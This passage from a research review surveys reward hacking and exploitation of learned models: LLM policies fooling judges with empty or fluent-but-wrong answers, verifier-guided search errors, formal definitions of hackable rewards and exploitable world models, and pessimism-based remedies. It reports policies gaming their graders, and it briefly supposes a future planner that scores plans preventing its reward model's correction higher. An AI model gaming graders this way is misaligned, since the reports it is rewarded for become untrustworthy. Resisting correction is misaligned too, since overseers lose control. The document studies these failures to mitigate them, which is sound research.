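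At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the verdict-only judges did on a fixed set of human-written stories, but they usually did worse as a source of reward. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached the higher gold rating, an Elo score computed from wins and losses as in chess. From their peaks to the end of training, policies lost an average of 130 points under reasoning judges and 60 under verdict-only ones. In one run with a reasoning judge, the gold rating peaked at 803 and ended at 501. At the same point in training, a policy whose judge was the same model without any judge training had reached 542.

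The mismatch also appeared within a single reasoning judge's training. The judge agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of the fixed pairs at step 250 and 82.3% at step 300. Yet training against the earlier version produced a better policy. Accuracy on a fixed test is therefore not enough to choose a judge, much as one-step prediction error was not enough to choose a world model for planning.

Raychev and colleagues' results do not establish that reasoning makes judges easier to exploit, because the two kinds of judge were trained by different methods, which may explain the difference. The gold model was also a verdict-only judge, so it may share preferences with the verdict-only judges that came out ahead. When a different and much larger model compared some of the best stories, the verdict-only side won 42 of 80 comparisons, too close to even to favor either side. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges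 in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the opposite ranking. Policies trained with small non-reasoning judges earned rising scores from those judges while their scores from the gold judge collapsed. With reasoning judges, the gold score peaked higher and then fell by less.

As in Gao and colleagues' 2022 results, the judge's size matters a great deal: with verdict-only judges, a 4-billion-parameter policy kept improving as the judge grew to 14 billion. But the policy's size seems to matter more than it did in 2022. Under the same 4-billion reasoning judge, the 8-billion policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion policy around step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end of training. Larger policies may peak earlier because they find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but the curves alone aren't enough to confirm this.

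### Which flaw a policy finds first

A judge may have many flaws, but a policy exploits only some of them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict, before training, which flaw a policy would exploit first. In their experiments, a judge checks the policy's answer to a mathematics problem against a reference answer, and its verdict is the only reward. They considered fourteen response patterns that contain no mathematical work but that some judges mark as correct.

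Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the rates at which these happen and call the product exposure. In a training step with 256 responses, the number they used, a pattern that appears in 2% of responses and that the judge wrongly accepts 60% of the time would receive about 3.1 undeserved rewards. A pattern that appears in 1% and is wrongly accepted 90% of the time would receive about 2.3. Training should therefore amplify the first pattern sooner, even though the judge is worse at rejecting the second.

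The 1.5-billion-parameter policy rarely produced any of these patterns on its own (19 times in 174,760 responses), so Lyu and colleagues added them through a short round of fine-tuning. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the fine-tuning examples, and they rotated these percentages among the patterns across three versions of the policy. This let them vary how often the policy produced a pattern while keeping the judge's flaws the same.

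The main experiment had 36 training runs with seven judges. Exploitation took hold in 12 runs, and in all 12 the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest judge error rate in 6 of those runs, and it was the one the policy had the greatest tendency to produce in 2. In five runs it ranked highest on neither factor. A pattern with twice the exposure took over in about half as many steps.

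Higher accuracy on ordinary answers did not make a judge harder to exploit. One judge, a fine-tuned version of another, was more accurate than the original (97.9% against 93.3%) but accepted some of the empty patterns far more readily. Policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems, and the original in one.

Seeding fourteen patterns at once replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, so Lyu and colleagues also ran six tests with only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. Exposure was right in all six tests. In four further runs, they blocked one pattern by rule, as a developer patching a known flaw might, and exposure correctly predicted the next pattern in three of these runs.

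Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, those the starting policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. The training method, GRPO, may explain this. It samples a group of answers to each problem, here eight, and scores each answer by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers, each accepted answer scores √(7(1 − q)/(8q)). An empty answer scores 2.47 if it is the only one accepted, but only 0.54 if it is one of six accepted. On a hard problem the exploit is often the only answer that earns a reward, so training pushes the policy strongly towards it. The hard and easy problems also came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not account for the entire contrast.

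Exposure predicts only the first takeover. In several runs, a second pattern later displaced the first, and the judge always accepted the second more often. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, being accepted no longer distinguishes an answer from the others, so only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can still gain.

This result may carry over only partly to ordinary training. The three control runs, which lacked the planted patterns, showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The evidence also comes from one small policy, one kind of mathematics and patterns the researchers already knew about, and a stronger policy could find flaws nobody thought to list. In general, a judge's error probably does no damage until the policy reaches it, just as a planner's success on a given task depended on whether the world model had an error within the search's reach.

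### Fluent answers that are wrong

Policies can also fool a judge with wrong answers that look like real solutions. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school problems, using judges without reference answers. One answer that fooled a 7-billion-parameter judge adds up the pictures three children drew. Every step is right until the last, which gives 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

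The table shows how 150 training steps changed the smaller policy's results on held-out problems. The second column gives the judge's skill before training, measured as the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

| Judge | Judge's initial skill | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
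| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.762 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.842 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Acceptance rose under every judge, while accuracy stayed flat or fell. Zhou found much the same when a model graded itself. Unlike in the curves of Gao and colleagues, training on the judge's reward never clearly improved accuracy, even at first. The short training recipe may be part of the reason. When Wang rewarded actual correctness instead, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained about 5 percentage points, but the 0.5-billion-parameter policy still showed no detectable gain. So for the smaller policy, the judge is a better explanation for the losses in the table than for the lack of gains.

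Wang's results suggest that how long a judge resists being fooled depends more on the judge's own quality than on the capability gap between judge and policy. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger advantage over its 0.5-billion policy than the 7-billion judge had over its 1.5-billion policy. If the gap mattered most, the 3-billion judge should have taken at least as long to fool, but its policy fooled it 3.5 times sooner. Judges that were more skilled at the start also tended to be fooled less deeply by the end of training, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between initial skill and depth of fooling over twelve combinations of policy and judge.

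Twelve combinations are too few to rule out the gap, and Wang doesn't claim to. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the policies they graded. The exception solved the problems about as well as its policy did, so the experiment barely tests the case that worries people most, a judge clearly weaker than the policy it grades. Across model families, a judge's size also doesn't guarantee that it will resist exploitation. On Wang's measure, 0 means the judge is no worse than at the start and 1 means it accepts practically every wrong answer. The three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

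### Search guided by a learned verifier

Searching over reasoning steps falls between the planner and the trained policy. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) studies a simple version, step-level beam search. The search might keep eight partial solutions to a problem. A language model writes eight possible next steps for each, a learned verifier scores the 64 results, and the search keeps the best eight. It repeats this until the solutions are complete. Some verifiers estimate the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer, and others judge whether its steps so far are correct.

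Using a verifier's scores to choose each step of a solution is planning against a learned value, where the partial solution is the state and the next step is the action. The dynamics are exact, because adding a step to a text has only one possible result, so the search can exploit only errors in the verifier's scores.

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) shows how selection on error affects each round of a search guided by a process reward model (PRM). A partial solution is viable if it can still lead to the right answer and a dead end if it can't. The search goes wrong when a dead end outscores every viable candidate.

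Suppose a viable candidate is truly better than a dead end by two standard deviations of the verifier's noise, which is normal and independent across candidates. When the verifier compares one of each, it scores the dead end higher only 8% of the time. With one viable candidate among 16, a dead end gets the top score 40% of the time. If widening the search to 64 candidates turns up viable ones at the same rate, giving four, the error rate falls to about 20%. If the extra candidates are all dead ends, it rises to 62%. A wider search therefore helps when the language model is good enough to supply more viable steps, but it can hurt on problems where such steps are rare.

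A long solution needs many such selections. If the search has a 5% chance of losing its last viable candidate at each step, the chance that it still has one after 20 steps is only 36%. Keeping several candidates lowers the risk, because dead ends must then outrank all the viable candidates and fill every place, but Joo and Klabjan show that some risk remains.

A verifier's small errors can add up even when the policy doesn't pick the highest-scoring output. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) give an example where the goal is to write random strings of *a*'s and *b*'s, but the verifier overrates every string that ends in *a* by a factor of 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, a sampler that follows these scores writes *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The excess is about one standard deviation over 400 letters, which is hard to notice, but nearly five over 10,000.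 The output drifts far from the target as it gets longer, even though the verifier's error never exceeds 10%. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a sampler that sometimes erases its latest steps can avoid this growth for a broad class of errors.

Yu and colleagues compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the model writes complete solutions independently, to measure when wider search stops helping. They counted a problem as covered if at least one final solution was correct. With one solution per problem, beam search guided by a step-checking verifier covered over 20 percentage points more of the grade-school problems than repeated sampling did. By 16 solutions it was behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On harder competition problems, search guided by the other kind of verifier was behind at 4 solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32. The shortfall grew with problem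 difficulty, and grew further on problems harder than any the verifier had trained on. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the model had written a viable step that the verifier then discarded.

This comparison favors repeated sampling, which is scored as correct if it produces a correct solution, even if it can't identify which one is correct. Joo and Klabjan score only the final answer from each method, and by that measure beam search compares less badly. They tested two language models on four sets of problems, comparing beam search with best-of-n, in which the same verifier judges only complete solutions. With 16 candidates, beam search did worse than best-of-n in six of the eight cases. With 64, beam search improved in all eight cases and did worse than best-of-n in only three, though it often gained little over best-of-n.

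In the same paper, Joo and Klabjan changed the selection rule to favour high-scoring candidates that differ from one another. With 64 candidates, this raised accuracy on competition problems from 76.6% to 78.8% for one model and from 66.4% to 70.2% for the other. If the verifier's errors were independent across candidates, choosing dissimilar ones should help little. The gain suggests that similar partial solutions tend to share the same overestimate, so a beam can fill up with variations on a single mistake.

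## Are these the same failure?

In many of the experiments so far, planners and trained policies both kept improving the proxy while the true objective stalled or fell. Similar failures can have different causes, though, and a remedy for one may not work on the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (May 2026) compares the two failures formally. It defines them as the same event with different sources of error, but the source still matters in the mathematics and in practice.

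### One event, two sources of error

A policy's visit count for a state and an action is the expected number of times it takes that action in that state, where a visit t steps ahead counts only γ to the power t. The return is each reward times its visit count, added up:

J = ⟨R, F⟩

R lists the rewards, F lists the visit counts, and the angle brackets mean "multiply entry by entry and add". F depends on both the policy and the dynamics, because both determine where the agent goes.

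Suppose a robot stands in a hall, where it earns 1 per step. It would earn 2 per step in the kitchen, but the kitchen door is shut. If the robot drives at the door, it gets stuck in the doorway, where it earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, the visit counts of any policy add up to 10. Staying in the hall gives a count of 10 in the hall and a return of 10. Driving at the door gives a count of 1 in the hall and 9 in the doorway, for a return of 1.

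We can now add one error at a time. A dynamics model that wrongly predicts an open door places the 9 visits in the kitchen instead of the doorway. A reward model that wrongly scores the doorway at 2 leaves the visits at the doorway but gives them too much reward.

| | Return from staying | Return from driving at the door |
|---|---|---|
| True dynamics, true reward | 10 | 1 |
| Learned dynamics, true reward | 10 | 19 |
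| True dynamics, learned reward | 10 | 19 |

Either way, an agent that maximizes the proxy drives into a shut door.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the reward version, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adapts it to dynamics:

- A proxy reward is hackable if some policy π has a higher return than another policy π′ under the true reward and a lower one under the proxy reward, with the same dynamics.
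- A learned dynamics model is exploitable if some π has a higher return than π′ under the true dynamics and a lower one under the learned dynamics, with the same reward.

Both definitions describe an inversion, a pair of policies that the proxy and the truth rank in opposite orders. Because only rankings matter, a reward model that doubles every true score is inaccurate but unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues show how easily a proxy becomes hackable with the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. Rewarding the attic and bedroom equally, but not the kitchen, is safe because no choice of rooms earns more reward than another while being worth less. Rewarding only the attic is unsafe because the proxy then ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together, which are worth twice as much. If the rooms are instead worth 1, 1.5 and 2, rewarding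 all three equally is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, equal rewards are unsafe because the kitchen alone is worth more than the other two rooms together but earns half as much reward.

The safe proxies here depend on the robot either cleaning a room or leaving it. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability, and the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time has a true value of 1.5 and a proxy reward of 0.5. Cleaning only the attic has a true value of 1 and a proxy reward of 1. The second policy is worth less but earns more proxy reward, so a proxy that was safe for the eight all-or-nothing policies is hackable once the robot can also choose policies in between.

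### Why a small change of policy is enough

The main theorem of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this is normal for both dynamics and rewards. The proof compares two gradients. At any policy, the gradient of the return is the direction in which a small change to the policy raises the return fastest. A small step raises the return if it is less than 90 degrees from the gradient, and lowers it if it is more than 90 degrees from it.

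If the true gradient and the proxy's gradient point in different directions, some step raises one return and lowers the other. Suppose a policy has two parameters. The proxy return rises by 1 per unit of the first parameter and does not depend on the second, while the true return rises by 1 per unit of either. Raising the first parameter by 0.01 and lowering the second by 0.02 then raises the proxy return by 0.01 and lowers the true return by 0.01, so the policies before and after the step are an inverted pair. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, any step that raises one return lowers the other.

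The remaining possibility is that the gradients point the same way everywhere in some region of policies. With finitely many states and actions, each return is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities, so gradients that are aligned throughout a small region are aligned at every policy that gives each action some probability. Any two such policies with the same proxy return are then connected by a path along which the proxy return, and therefore the true return, is constant. The true return is thus an increasing function of the proxy return, and the two rank all policies identically.

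The theorem applies when the two returns are non-trivial (neither return is the same for every policy) and non-equivalent (they don't put the policies in the same order). The policy set must also contain an open subset, meaning at least one policy together with every sufficiently small variation on it, in every state. Examples include the set of all policies that depend only on the current state, the set of those within a fixed margin of the best return, and the set of those that nearly always take the same action in a given state. Assuming a competent or almost deterministic optimizer therefore doesn't avoid the result.

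The theorem doesn't strictly cover many language models, because they fail its open-subset condition. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token contexts. Many language models have fewer parameters than that, so they cannot adjust their behaviour in every context independently, and their possible policies contain no open subset. The step with the two gradients still works if we compute the gradients with respect to the model's parameters. To avoid an inversion, the proxy and the truth would have to agree on the direction of improvement at every setting of those parameters, which is very unlikely for a learned proxy.

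### An inversion is not yet a failure

By the theorem, an inverted pair of policies exists, but the inversion may be small. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* includes two pairs of dynamics models, found by random search, for a small world in which returns lie between 0 and 10. The largest inversion had a margin of 4.35 in one pair of models and 0.66 in the other. The models in the pair with the smaller inversion differed more in their transition probabilities (by at most 0.81, against 0.64, on a scale where 1 is complete disagreement). So the size of a model's error doesn't determine how badly it misranks policies.

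Even when an inversion exists, an optimizer may not reach it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments, which used gridworlds, trees and randomly generated environments. The researchers made each proxy by blending the true reward with another random one, so many proxies were close to the true reward, and the percentage would be different for other proxies. The count also leaves out proxies that did harm from the start.

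Some inversions are also harmless. The definition counts a policy that scores poorly on the proxy but highly on the true objective, and Skalse and colleagues note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They call their definition arguably too strict.

*Correlated Proxies (2024)* offers a less strict definition. It starts from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and counts an optimized policy as reward hacking only if its true reward is lower than the base policy's. In the earlier best-of-n example, inverted pairs were certainly present once the gold score began to fall, at 4 nats, but hacking in the looser sense would begin only at 16 nats, where the whole gain is gone. A developer needs the looser definition to judge whether optimization was worth doing at all, but has to know where the decline starts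 to decide when to stop.

### Where the mathematics differs

The return J = ⟨R, F⟩ is linear in the reward, which enters once as a multiplier, but not in the dynamics, which enter through F at every step. For example, where the agent is after ten steps depends on all ten transitions.

A robot on a ledge earns 1 per step until it falls, which happens with probability p at each step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, its return is 10 if p = 0, 5.3 if p = 0.1 and 3.6 if p = 0.2. Averaging two reward functions always averages their returns, but averaging the dynamics with p = 0 and p = 0.2 gives p = 0.1 and a return of 5.3, while the two returns average 6.8.

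*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* uses linearity to explain geometrically why the true reward rises and then falls. The visit counts that policies can achieve form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. The true reward and the proxy are two directions in the same space, and the angle between them measures how much they disagree. Optimization moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it hits a face, then along that face. If the angle is below 90 degrees, the first stretch improves the true reward, but each later turn may then reduce it. A wrong dynamics model changes the solid itself, moving the same policy to a different point, so it doesn't fit this picture. The original proof that hacking is unavoidable relied on linearity and doesn't carry over to dynamics, but the proof with gradients covers both cases.

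Every case of exploitation can be rewritten as a case of hacking. If the learned dynamics rank two policies in the wrong order, a new reward can produce the same wrong order under the true dynamics. For each state and action, this reward is the worse policy's true visit count minus the better policy's. It is positive where the worse policy's count is higher and negative where it is lower, so the worse policy earns a higher total reward.

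Staying has a count of 10 for "stay in the hall", while driving has a count of 1 for "drive from the hall" and 9 for the doorway. The new reward is therefore −10 for staying in the hall, +1 for driving from it and +9 in the doorway. Under this reward, staying returns −100 and driving returns 82. The robot now drives into the door because the reward is wrong, even though the dynamics are correct. The construction has limited practical use because it requires the true visit counts and guarantees only that this one pair of policies is ranked in the wrong order. The new reward may rank other policies differently from the learned dynamics model.

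The rewriting can also fail in the other direction. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it presses a green button and 0 whenever it presses a red one, wherever it is, and compare the policies "always green" and "always red". A proxy that rewards red instead of green reverses their order, so the true reward and the proxy are hackable. But the true reward doesn't depend on where a press leads, so "always green" returns 10 and "always red" returns 0 under every possible dynamics model, and no wrong prediction can reverse their order. A language model that writes a single answer for a judge is in much the same position. The answer is exactly the text it wrote, so there are no dynamics to mispredict, and only the judge can be wrong.

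Another difference appears when the set of policies is finite. This is the case for a planner that chooses from a fixed list of plans, and for an agent in a finite world that always takes the same action in a given state. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for finite policy sets, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. A designer can find one by gradually changing the true reward into its negative, which reverses every preference. Two policies must tie before their order reverses, so stopping at the first such tie gives a proxy that loses a distinction between policies but reverses none.

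*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this result by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. With only two policies they always do, and the proxy then ranks the two correctly, ties them or reverses them, which makes it equivalent, trivial or hackable, respectively. With more policies the condition is easy to meet, but the result guarantees only that a safe proxy exists. A reward learned from data may not be safe, and Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable.

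For dynamics, even this guarantee fails in general. Suppose there are two states, each the starting point half the time, and action A earns 1 in one state while action B earns 1 in the other. With γ = 0.9, a policy that always takes the rewarded action returns 10 and one that never does returns 0, whatever the dynamics are. A policy that always takes A returns between 0.5 and 9.5, because its first action earns 0.5 on average. Every dynamics model therefore ranks the three policies in the same order, so every model is unexploitable and equivalent to the truth. This rules out a general guarantee, like the one for rewards, that some unexploitable model is not equivalent to the truth. Nobody has found a simple condition that identifies the safe dynamics models for a finite policy set, although a short enough planning horizon does rule out large inversions.

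### Differences in practice

Dynamics errors can compound. A world model predicts far ahead by using each prediction as input for the next. *SkyJEPA (2026)* explains that a model of a quadrotor drone therefore soon predicts from states the drone was never in. If every step adds 1 millimetre of new error and enlarges the existing error by 10%, the prediction is off by about 1.2 metres after 50 steps. If each step shrinks the existing error by 10%, the total never exceeds 1 centimetre. Reward errors do not feed back in this way when the dynamics are right. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward model that is off by at most 0.1 per step gives a return that is off by at most 1.

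Measurements show both kinds of growth. In *SmallWorlds (2025)*, the error of MoSim, a model that predicts each state only from the one before, grew exponentially with prediction length, while the errors of three other models grew much less. On a task with a spinning object, the error even fell, probably because the object comes to rest. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models (2026)*, a model similar to LeWM made predictions for long robot-arm tasks. Several had visible errors from step 50, and all three examples from one benchmark were badly wrong by step 100. The predictions of a model trained with a different method degraded less, and policies trained in that model improved as the imagined runs grew longer, at least over the lengths tested. Better training can therefore reduce compounding, though *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models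 (2026)* reviews several countermeasures and concludes that none eliminates it. The contrast with rewards isn't absolute either, because a learned verifier's small errors can also build up over a long text when it guides a solution step by step, as they did in the example with strings of *a*'s and *b*'s.

A second practical difference is how the optimizer finds an error. The planner on the Wall task scored 9,000 action sequences before the agent moved, so the first visible sign of a fault in the model was the failing plan. A model-free policy, which learns from rewards for its own outputs without predicting outcomes, has to produce an exploit before training can reinforce it. Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation in their control runs, where the policy rarely produced the empty patterns on its own.

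This affects how much warning developers get. When a policy starts to exploit a reward model, the first exploits appear among its samples, and people who read them can correct the reward model before the behaviour spreads. A planner can go from no exploit to a complete one in a single decision, and the result may be irreversible. A sufficiently capable planner might also predict that people will correct its reward model, and the current reward model could then give higher scores to plans that prevent the correction. No planner described so far is remotely able to do this, so for now the concern is about future agents.

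However, how an error is found depends on the optimizer, not on which model is wrong. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) gave a planner an exact simulator and a reward model trained on human comparisons, so only the reward could be wrong. On a task in which a robot arm opens a drawer, the planner searched among variations on the actions of a policy cloned from demonstrations. The cloned policy opened the drawer in all 10 runs. The planner opened it in all 20 runs with gentle search but in none with hard search, when the arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle. Hard search did help on another task, opening a window. The Doom controller, conversely, was a trained policy that exploited a dynamics model. Planners and trained policies can each exploit both kinds of model. An agent can find an error without acting when it has a model in which it can try actions out.

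The last difference is how errors are noticed. An agent can detect a dynamics error by executing a plan and comparing the state it reached with the state it predicted, so nobody has to judge the result. The prediction alone is much less informative, because the failing plans that Tian and colleagues found looked realistic inside the model. On Cube, 95% of these plans' predicted end states were as close to the training data as real frames are.

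Execution tests only the path taken, and it exposes a model's error only if the sensors record what the model got wrong. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and kept driving, dragging the person along. The error had serious consequences but apparently produced no surprise in the car's data.

A reward error produces no mismatch between prediction and outcome. The robot arrives where its model predicted, or the chatbot prints the answer it chose, and somebody still has to decide whether the result is good. Depending on what that person is asked, their answer can expose a dynamics error or reinforce it. As Bhamidipaty and colleagues point out, someone asked which of the two imagined maze routes does the task better may well choose the three-step route through the wall. The same person would probably reject that route if asked which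 is more realistic.

Human judgment can also be least reliable where an optimizer depends on it most. For the drawer task, a person compared 300 pairs of clips. They could not decide 55 of the pairs, and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the rest. When Bakshi and Bose retrained the reward model with all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It did equally well when 55 random pairs were dropped, but never opened the drawer when the 55 undecided pairs were dropped. Success depended on the order of exactly those attempts that looked equally good to a person. The reward model had also agreed with 97% of the held-out comparisons, so its test accuracy did not reveal the problem. The failure was still obvious to anyone who looked at the drawer, but a subtly wrong answer to a hard question won't be.

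| | Learned dynamics | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| What the model gets wrong | Where actions lead | How good the results are |
| Effect of an error on the return | Nonlinear | Linear |
| Rewriting one failure as the other | Always possible for an inverted pair | Not always possible |
| Safe imperfect proxy on a finite policy set | No general guarantee known | Exists unless all visit counts lie on one line |
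| Errors over many steps | Can feed on themselves and grow | Add up, if the dynamics are right |
| Finding an error without acting | Possible, because the search runs inside the model | Possible for a planner, while a model-free policy must first produce the exploit |
| What exposes an error | Comparing the predicted state with the one reached | Somebody's judgment of the result |

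## Does penalizing uncertainty work in both settings?

An error in a learned model does harm only if the optimizer picks an option that the error makes look better than it is. A designer may therefore only need to steer the optimizer away from options whose estimates are based on little data, rather than remove every error. Pessimism does this by subtracting a margin from each estimate for how wrong it could be. The optimizer then picks the option with the highest adjusted estimate.

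Let J(π) be the true return of a policy π, Ĵ(π) its estimated return, and b(π) an allowance that the error never exceeds. Then Ĵ(π) − b(π) is a lower bound on the true return. If π̂ is the policy with the highest lower bound, then for any other policy π,

J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − b(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π) − b(π) ≥ J(π) − 2b(π).

The middle step holds because π̂ has the highest lower bound, and the outer steps hold because no estimate is off by more than its allowance. If π is the best policy, then π̂ falls short of it by at most twice the uncertainty about π, no matter how uncertain the estimates for the other policies are.

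An optimizer that doesn't penalize uncertainty has a weaker guarantee. It can fall short of the best policy by as much as the uncertainty about that policy plus the uncertainty about the policy it chose. The second uncertainty tends to be large because the optimizer selects policies partly for the errors in their estimated value. To keep that uncertainty small, the data would have to cover every policy the optimizer might choose. With pessimism, the data need to cover only one good policy, a condition theorists call single-policy concentrability.

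Suppose a casino has records of 101 slot machines. One pays out on 60% of plays and has 1,000 recorded plays. The other hundred pay out on 50% and have one recorded play each. About fifty of those paid out on their one recorded play, so an optimizer that picks the highest average picks one of them. If it first subtracts 1/√n from the average of a machine with n recorded plays, the 60% machine scores about 0.57 and the others score zero at best. The optimizer then picks the best machine, even though its records of the other hundred are nearly worthless.

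In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) prove a similar result for decisions over many steps. They call the loss from poorly covered options that look good by chance "spurious correlation", and show that a valid penalty eliminates it. The remaining loss comes from not having data on the best policy. If one of the casino's machines paid out on 90% of plays but nobody had recorded its results, no method could identify it from the records. Jin and colleagues also show that, for problems with a certain linear structure, their pessimistic algorithm comes close to the best any algorithm can do with the same data.

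The short proof above holds whether the error is in the dynamics or the reward, so in theory pessimism carries over completely, but in practice this depends on whether anyone can compute a valid b.

### Subtracting an uncertainty penalty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, applied the idea to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out. The agent trains on simulated experience from a learned dynamics model, and each simulated step earns a reduced reward:

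r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u(s, a) is an upper bound on the model's error for action a in state s, and λ converts that error into lost return. If u is a valid bound, a policy's return in the penalized model never exceeds its true return, and the guarantee has the same factor of two as the proof above.

Nobody knows how to compute such a bound for a neural network. MOPO therefore trains an ensemble of networks that each predict the next state and a standard deviation for that prediction, and uses the largest standard deviation as u. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee and leave λ for the user to tune.

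The MOPO paper compares MOPO with the same kind of algorithm without the penalty on twelve datasets of simulated robots that run, hop and walk. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert. The penalty improved the score on eleven datasets and raised the average from 23.5 to 36.7. On the twelfth, which included recordings of a fully trained hopping robot, it lowered the score from 56.0 to 23.7, while imitating the recordings scored 111.9.

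The penalty helped most on a task that differed from the recorded one. The recordings showed a four-legged robot learning to run forward, and the new task rewarded running at a 30-degree angle. The agent's average return was 14 without the penalty and 2,531 with it. The best recorded episode would have earned 2,312 under the new reward, so a penalty doesn't necessarily confine an agent to the behavior in its data.

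Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, used a hard cutoff instead of a gradual penalty. They trained four dynamics models and measured the largest distance between any two of their predictions:

disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖f_i(s, a) − f_j(s, a)‖

If this exceeds a threshold, the simulated agent moves to a state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it earns −κ at every step. Otherwise the simulation continues.

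When Kidambi and colleagues trained a policy in the unmodified model, its return in the real environment improved at first and then, on three of four robots, could fall quickly after a few hundred updates. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with reward models. With the cutoff, the real return rose almost steadily, and the return in the pessimistic model never substantially exceeded it. MOReL averaged 64.4 across the twelve datasets, compared with about 37 for MOPO, and scored 108.7 on the hopping data on which MOPO had failed. This doesn't show that a hard cutoff is better in general, because the two methods also train their policies and estimate uncertainty differently. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has the advantage of letting an agent cross a short uncertain stretch and return to familiar ground.

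Both designs are still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies MOPO's penalty to a learned simulator for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends simulated runs at uncertain transitions. This amounts to MOReL's design with a reward of zero after the halt.

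For reward models, the corresponding rules act on the score of a whole answer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models R₁ to R₅ on the same comparisons and tested two pessimistic ways to combine their scores for an answer a to a prompt q:

- worst case: the minimum of R₁(q, a), …, R₅(q, a)
- uncertainty-weighted: the mean of the five scores − λ × their variance

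The experiments used the design of Gao and colleagues, in which a larger gold model serves as the true objective. Some also flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate the rate at which human raters disagree. With best-of-n selection, the ensembles reached gold scores up to about 30% higher than single reward models when the labels were clean and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy.

Much of this gain came from averaging, since the plain mean of the five scores improved results by a similar amount. Pessimism itself helped when the labels were noisy. The gold score then eventually declined under the plain mean, but did not decline under the two pessimistic rules with up to 12,500 answers. In reinforcement learning, pessimism reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty, weighted at 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which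 noticeably lowered performance.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) uses a small world with two rooms to show why averaging can help. The agent earns reward for staying in the inner room, so the training data contain little about the outer one, and a single reward network sometimes wrongly predicts high rewards there. When McKinney and colleagues trained new agents from scratch on a single network's rewards, some did much better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse. With the mean of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original. The false rewards differed from network to network, so averaging reduced them.

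Dynamics models all predict the same measurable quantity, but a reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between its scores for answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to all its scores for a prompt would change none of its comparisons. If one of five models happens to score every answer to a prompt 5 points lower than the others, the minimum will usually come from that model, and the other four will hardly affect the result. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore add a training term that pulls the sum of each compared pair's scores towards zero.

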